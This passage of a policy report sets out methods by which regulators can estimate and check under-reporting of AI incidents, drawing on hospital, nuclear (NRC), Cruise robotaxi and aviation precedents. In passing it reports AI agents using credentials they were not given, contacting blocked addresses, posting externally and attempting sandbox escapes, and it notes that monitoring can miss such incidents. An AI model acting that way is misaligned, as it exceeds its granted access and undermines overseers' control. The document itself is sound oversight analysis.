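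The office also asked why the other reports were missing. Hospital administrators said that staff had not regarded 61 per cent of all the events as reportable, and that another 25 per cent were of a kind staff commonly reported but hadn't on that occasion. By this account, confusion about what to report was a much bigger problem than failure to report events that staff recognised as reportable, but the administrators had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to concealment.

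### What carries over to AI developers

The hospital reporting rates can't be applied to AI developers, because they differ by a factor of more than ten even within one industry in one country. If developers reported 14 per cent of incidents, 12 reports would imply about 86 incidents, but at the rate from the three-hospital study they would imply more than 1,000. Hospital staff were also reporting to their own employer, whereas a developer reports to the state after its staff and lawyers have decided what to disclose.

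The inspector general's study used a more useful method. It took a random sample of patients, searched their records for every harmful event, and then compared those events with the ones staff had reported. This measures the reporting rate directly, without requiring two independent lists. A regulator with enough access could do the same by choosing random days or test runs, having outsiders review the full records, and checking which reportable events the developer had disclosed.

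Triggers could make such a review practical by narrowing down which records to read. Reviewers might look for signs of the kind of behaviour seen in 2026, such as an agent using login details its task hadn't supplied, posting on an outside website or repeatedly trying to reach a blocked address. In a review of its older activity, OpenAI found the Medicare breach two months after it happened, which suggests that checking old records can uncover incidents that live monitoring missed. As with alerts, reviewers should also read some records that set off no triggers.

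Like the inspector general, a regulator should also ask the developer why it didn't report each missing incident. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers didn't intend. Developers may be unsure what to report, as hospital staff were, and a clearer definition would help with that. It wouldn't help if a developer's staff had recognised an event as reportable and the developer still hadn't reported it.

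The greatest obstacle is the small number of developers and incidents. Hospitals treat millions of patients, and an admission is a natural unit to sample and count. AI tests have no equally natural unit, since one test can involve a thousand agents. The few companies involved also differ greatly in how much they disclose and how closely outsiders watch them. A combined estimate can conceal that one company reports almost nothing if another reports a lot, but separate estimates rest on very little data. Even if a full review found 15 reportable incidents at one company, 6 of which it had reported, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its reporting rate would run from 20 to 64 per cent.

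Statisticians can allow for some kinds of dependence between sources by using three or more lists, for example by adding complaints from affected organisations and tips from employees, but they would need many more incidents than regulators are likely to have in a year. For now, the most useful result in the invented example is the nine incidents that outsiders found and developers hadn't reported. The regulator can ask about each of those, but it can't do the same for the estimated eight others because it has no dates, companies or victims for them.

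## Deciding what a disagreement means and how to respond

When outsiders find an incident that a developer never reported, or a developer's report contradicts a government test, there are usually several possible explanations more ordinary than concealment. A regulator can check most of them without accusing anyone.

The regulator should ask the developer to preserve its logs, alerts, messages and drafts of the report before anyone knows why the report and the independent findings disagree, because these records may be gone by the time anyone suspects dishonesty. If the model may still be causing harm, stopping that harm should also come before explaining the disagreement.

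### Five explanations to check in order

The explanations below start with the easiest to check and end with the one that needs the most proof. They aren't ranked by likelihood.

1. **Mismatched conditions.** The report and the test may concern different model versions, filters, tools or instructions. The regulator needs the settings for both, and then a retest under the incident's conditions. If the disagreement disappears, the conditions explain it. If it remains with everything important held constant, they don't.

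2. **Different definitions.** A tester may count every attempt to leave a sandbox, while the developer counts only what the law makes reportable. The next thing to get is the developer's list of the events it considered, with its reasons for not reporting them. The regulator can then sort the same events under both definitions and see whether the totals agree. This explanation fails if an event meets the developer's own reading of the law and the developer still didn't report it.

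3. **Failed detection.** The developer may not have known. To find out, an auditor can replay the incident's records through the monitoring software as it was configured at the time. If it raises no alert, the developer probably missed the incident, although staff could have heard about it some other way. If it does raise one, the auditor needs to find out who read the original alert. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert two weeks beforehand, so the failure lay in what staff made of it.

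4. **A faulty test.** The test may have contained a broken task, scored cheating as success or given the model misleading instructions. The regulator should read the transcripts and ask a second team to repeat the test with its own software. If the second team gets the same result, a fault in the first team's set-up is unlikely. The testers hold these records, so this check can run alongside the first three.

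5. **Withholding or a false statement.** This requires dated evidence that someone responsible for the report knew the missing fact before the developer filed it. Drafts are especially useful, because they may show a sentence that somebody removed. Evidence that the authors didn't know, or that the company had already told the regulator in another document, would weigh against it.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A company may have poor monitoring and also leave the few incidents it detects out of its reports. A company could also fail to detect incidents on purpose, by switching off a monitor to avoid learning something it would have to report.

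### How many reports to expect

Sometimes the disagreement is between numbers. A test finds that a model often misbehaves, but the developer reports very few incidents. The regulator can estimate how many reports to expect with a simple formula:

expected reports = comparable runs × test rate × transfer factor × share detected × share meeting the legal definition × share filed.

"Comparable runs" are uses of the model on tasks similar to the test. The transfer factor is the rate in real use divided by the rate in the test. It accounts for the remaining differences, such as filters and supervision.

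Suppose, for illustration, that a model carries out 200,000 comparable runs in a year. The test rate is 8 per cent, close to the 8.2 per cent in AISI's July evaluation, and the transfer factor is 0.01. That gives 200,000 × 0.08 × 0.01, or 160 events. If the developer detects half of them, 5 per cent of the detected events meet the legal definition, and the developer reports every one that does, the regulator receives 4 reports.

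The next table shows the effect of changing each factor while holding the others fixed. The range for the test rate is the statistical interval for AISI's result, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Factor | Starting value | Range tried | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable runs | 200,000 | 100,000 to 300,000 | 2 to 6 |
| Test rate | 8% | 4.5% to 14.4% | 2.3 to 7.2 |
| Transfer factor | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 40 |
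| Share detected | 50% | 20% to 90% | 1.6 to 7.2 |
| Share meeting the legal definition | 5% | 1% to 20% | 0.8 to 16 |
| Share filed | 100% | 25% to 100% | 1 to 4 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so the factors that matter most are those the regulator knows least about. Here the transfer factor matters most because it changes the answer a hundredfold, while the legal definition changes it twentyfold. Running the original test a thousand more times would make the test rate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty in either of the other two.

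If only one report arrives, the developer may have withheld three out of four reportable incidents. But the regulator would also expect one report from a completely honest developer if the transfer factor were 0.0025, because there would have been only 40 events. The regulator can't distinguish these cases from the count alone. Receiving the expected four reports wouldn't establish honesty either, because a developer that hid three-quarters of its reportable incidents would still file four if the transfer factor were 0.04.

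Even a complete absence of reports is ambiguous. If incidents occur independently and the expected number is 4, the chance of receiving no reports is only about 2 per cent, so their absence would look like strong evidence against the developer. But with a transfer factor of 0.001, the expected number falls to 0.4 and the chance of receiving none rises to 67 per cent.

The regulator can learn the most by having outsiders review a random sample of real use. In 5,000 comparable runs, they should find about four events if the transfer factor is 0.01 and probably none if it is 0.001. They would need to protect users' privacy, perhaps by running an automated search on the developer's own systems and reading mainly the runs it flags. Auditors can estimate the share detected by planting events, and the legal share by classifying a sample of known events.

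The formula also treats serious and trivial events as equally easy to detect, which is unlikely. If the developer detects 90 per cent of reportable events, the expected number rises from 4 to about 7, even if it detects a much smaller share of other events.

### How the US nuclear regulator handles the same problem

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined companies' own figures with outside evidence since 2000, when it introduced its Reactor Oversight Process. The previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

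Plant operators send the NRC performance indicators every quarter. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public ones, including the number of unplanned shutdowns ("scrams") per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Using a rate prevents a plant that ran for only half the year from looking unusually safe. NRC inspectors, some of whom work at the plant permanently, look for problems separately. The NRC gives each indicator and inspection finding a colour, from Green through White and Yellow to Red, according to its significance for safety.

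The two sets of colours go into an "Action Matrix", which largely settles the response in advance. The NRC (2026) version works as follows:

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything is Green, apart from any White findings the operator identified itself | routine inspections |
| 2 | other White results | the operator analyses the causes, and the NRC inspects its analysis |
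| 3 | one Yellow result | a deeper inspection, with the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | several Yellow results or one Red | a wide-ranging inspection, written commitments from the operator and possibly legal orders |
| 5 | the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | a shutdown order |

Two of the matrix's rules would suit AI incidents well. If an indicator and an inspection finding have the same underlying cause, the NRC doesn't count them twice. And if a bad indicator returns to Green before the NRC has inspected the problem, the case stays open until the inspection is complete. Under the second rule, an AI developer that updated its model after an incident would still have to show that it had found and fixed the cause.

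The NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) also sets out a procedure for figures that don't match the evidence. Staff first try to resolve the discrepancy with the operator, who may have made a mistake or misread the reporting guidance. A discrepancy is "major" if correcting it would push the indicator over a threshold. Suppose the threshold is three scrams per 7,000 hours, and a plant that ran for 6,500 hours reports two scrams when it had three. The correct rate is 3.2 per 7,000 hours instead of 2.2, so adding the missing scram changes the indicator's colour.

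If a major or recurring discrepancy remains unresolved, the NRC turns the indicator grey on its public website and marks it with a "D". It then collects the data itself, for instance from operating logs, or carries out extra inspections. The indicator stays grey until the operator has corrected the cause and the NRC has verified that the operator can report accurately. The operator therefore gains nothing by prolonging the dispute, and the NRC doesn't have to prove dishonesty before it stops relying on the figure.

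The NRC generally reserves fines for conduct such as deliberately misreporting required information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. A plant can therefore be fined for deliberately misreporting a minor fault, while a dangerous fault that it reports honestly can lead to much closer inspection instead.

### Where nuclear oversight has failed

The process missed one of the most serious problems in its history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held in the high-pressure coolant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and its assessments of the operator had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. In 2006 the operator admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC, and agreed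 to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

None of the indicators measured corrosion of the lid, and inspectors had relied partly on what the operator told them, so neither source revealed the danger.

The NRC has also weakened some of its checks. Operators submit the indicators voluntarily, but the law requires the data to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Inspectors used to test this by regularly comparing a sample of plant records with the reported figures. The NRC retired that procedure in 2026, although its description of the framework still includes routine verification. Inspectors can pursue a discrepancy that they or the operator happen to notice, but a dishonest operator has less reason to expect its figures to be checked.

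More cuts followed a vote on 25 March 2026. Together with other changes, some still only proposed, they reduce routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC's staff justified the cuts partly by noting that reactors now have about half as many scrams a year as in the early 2000s. Scrams are hard to hide, so this is good evidence of improvement. They also cited a drop of about 70 per cent in findings and indicators worse than Green. That is weaker support, because the NRC had changed some thresholds for security findings, and inspectors can only grade the problems they find.

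Shortly afterwards, the NRC decided to phase out the mock terrorist attacks it led at every plant every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). These exercises are the closest nuclear equivalent to a government institute's test of a dangerous capability, because they show whether a defence works when someone attacks it.

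AI regulators would also have trouble copying the matrix exactly. The NRC bases its colour ratings on decades of operating data and detailed models of how reactor accidents develop. Nobody can yet say how many sandbox escapes per 100,000 runs should count as Yellow. A regulator could still decide in advance what would trigger a retest, an audit or a restriction, and revise the triggers as evidence accumulates.

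### The Cruise robotaxi reports

An incident report from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, left out the most important fact, which was that its car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her as it tried to pull over with her trapped underneath.

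Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first report, filed the next day, or in its follow-up report later that month.

Video of the crash showed the dragging that the reports had omitted. Cruise showed officials footage at a meeting on 3 October, but its staff didn't point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another government agency. The DMV obtained the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

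Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had tried to play the full version but that a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing it properly. Cruise's staff had intended to play the video without describing what it showed.

Four of the five explanations can be ruled out here. The reports and the video concerned the same car and the same crash, so neither mismatched conditions nor a faulty test could explain the difference. Differing definitions could not explain it either, because any reasonable definition of a crash would include what the car did to the victim immediately afterwards. The company had also not failed to detect the dragging, since Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company met the DMV. The remaining explanation is that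 the company left the dragging out of its reports, which leaves open whether it did so intentionally.

The investigation that Cruise paid for reached a milder conclusion on that question than the criminal case did. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and said the evidence didn't establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

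The financial penalties were modest:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in June 2024;
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in September 2024, with extra reporting duties;
- a criminal fine of $500,000, in November 2024.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, and the first came eight months after the crash. The DMV's suspension came 22 days after the crash and stopped the company's driverless service in California. General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business in December 2024, though the cost and difficulty of the technology also played a part.

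An AI regulator may not have such a fast remedy. Cruise needed a permit to operate, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to get one before releasing a frontier model. California's proposed power to order shutdowns would be limited to extreme dangers, so a regulator couldn't routinely use it to respond to incomplete reports.

### Matching the response to the explanation

A restriction depends on whether the model is still dangerous, while a penalty depends on how the developer behaved. A company that honestly missed a serious failure may have to suspend the model's internet access while it repairs its monitoring. If a company lied about a harmless event, it may deserve a fine but no restriction.

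| Explanation | First response | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched conditions | retest under the incident's conditions; add the missing settings to the report | the retest still contradicts the report |
| Different definitions | request the list of events; tell all developers which reading is correct; have the developer amend its reports | the developer keeps using a reading that the regulator has rejected |
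| Failed detection | audit the monitoring and search older records | similar incidents go unnoticed again, or the gap leaves a serious danger uncontrolled |
| Faulty test | have the testers correct and reissue their result | a sound repeat finds the same danger |
| Withholding or a false statement | formally demand the records; seek a penalty if they confirm it | the developer does it again, or the hidden danger continues |

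Asking the developer to amend its report is a mild step, but the regulator should keep the original. Otherwise nobody can later check what the developer first claimed, or notice if its corrections always make incidents look worse than it first reported.

A deadline for each step also helps, because a developer could otherwise answer every request with a new explanation and stay at the first row of the table for a year. If the developer doesn't supply the settings needed for a retest, the regulator can stop relying on the report until the matter is resolved, as the NRC does with a grey indicator. In California, the regulator would have to do this privately because the reports are confidential, but the Office of Emergency Services could tell the other agencies it shares them with.

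### Whether penalties discourage honesty

Developers often find the evidence that contradicts their own reports. If a company reviews its old logs, discovers that an incident was worse than it had claimed and then pays a fine for saying so, it may decide not to review them next time. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly warn, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

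Under-reporting is also common without such a threat. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to know about the risk, or when the law gives some protection to those who report.

A penalty for disclosing an incident can give a company a reason to hide it. In a hypothetical case, a company that hides an incident has a 10 per cent chance of being caught by the state and fined $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53. Hiding the incident therefore has an expected cost of $100,000. If the penalty for disclosing it is $300,000, disclosure costs three times as much. The regulator could reduce the penalty for disclosure to below $100,000, or use audits and outside searches to raise the chance of detection above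 30 per cent, which would bring the expected cost of hiding the incident above $300,000.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and some of their staff would refuse to hide an incident whatever the consequences. But concern for reputation can also strengthen the incentive to hide incidents, because reporting one honestly is certain to bring bad publicity and hiding it may bring none.

Abolishing penalties would be unfair in a different way, because a developer that searched hard and reported everything would look more dangerous than a competitor that didn't look, and would gain nothing in return. A company may also leave out a fact its staff already know, as Cruise did. Reassurance wouldn't have corrected that omission, because the company hadn't failed to discover anything. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose both protection from liability for companies that take part in reporting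 and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The two are compatible if the law protects companies for finding and disclosing problems but not for lying about them.

### Designing a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from some penalties if they meet certain conditions. Its details determine whether it encourages people to be honest or only helps them avoid penalties.

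Aviation has one of the best-known systems for protecting people who report safety problems. Pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but can't punish anyone. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, hadn't committed it deliberately and had no recent violations. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

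The separation between NASA and the FAA would be easy to copy, but anonymity would be harder to provide. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers, so a description of the model or test would often identify the company. Kolt and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest removing names from reports shared with other developers and outside experts, while giving the identified version to government bodies that can keep it secure. That would protect a company's reputation, but not shield it from the regulator.

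Nuclear power offers a more suitable model. In January 2026, the NRC decided in *Staff Requirements* (2026) that White findings identified by the operator itself would no longer count in the Action Matrix, which the NRC uses to set its level of oversight. An operator can therefore avoid heavier oversight by finding a problem itself, but it must still show NRC inspectors that it dealt with the problem. Yellow and Red findings, which are more serious, count regardless of who identifies them. The change is too recent to show whether operators now find and report more problems.

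The same decision told NRC staff to define clearly when a finding counts as identified by the operator. A clear definition would matter at least as much in AI. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, but only after another attack had become public. A sensible rule might give credit if the developer reported before an outsider asked about that particular incident, whatever had prompted the search. Developers would sometimes get credit for reviews that began because of a public scandal, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of learning about incidents that nobody else has found.

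It would be safer to reward good testing with a longer deadline for the full incident report, while still requiring a short notice of every incident, than to let testing replace reporting. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from certain mandatory reports if it carried out enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This would reward testing, but it would remove the evidence needed to check whether the tests were right, and the developers whose tests looked best would have to report the least about what happened after release.

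Protection from lawsuits also needs limits. If reporting an incident gave a company complete immunity, the victims could no longer sue it. The law could instead bar the regulator from fining a company on the basis of a voluntary correction, but leave victims free to sue and prosecutors free to use evidence from other sources.

SB 53 provides a partial safe harbour by excusing false statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. But it leaves corrections optional, so a developer that discovers a mistake in its report may decide it is safer to stay silent than to supply proof of the error. The legislature could require a correction within, say, ten days of discovery and rule out penalties for the original mistake if it was honest. A developer that missed the deadline would lose this protection.
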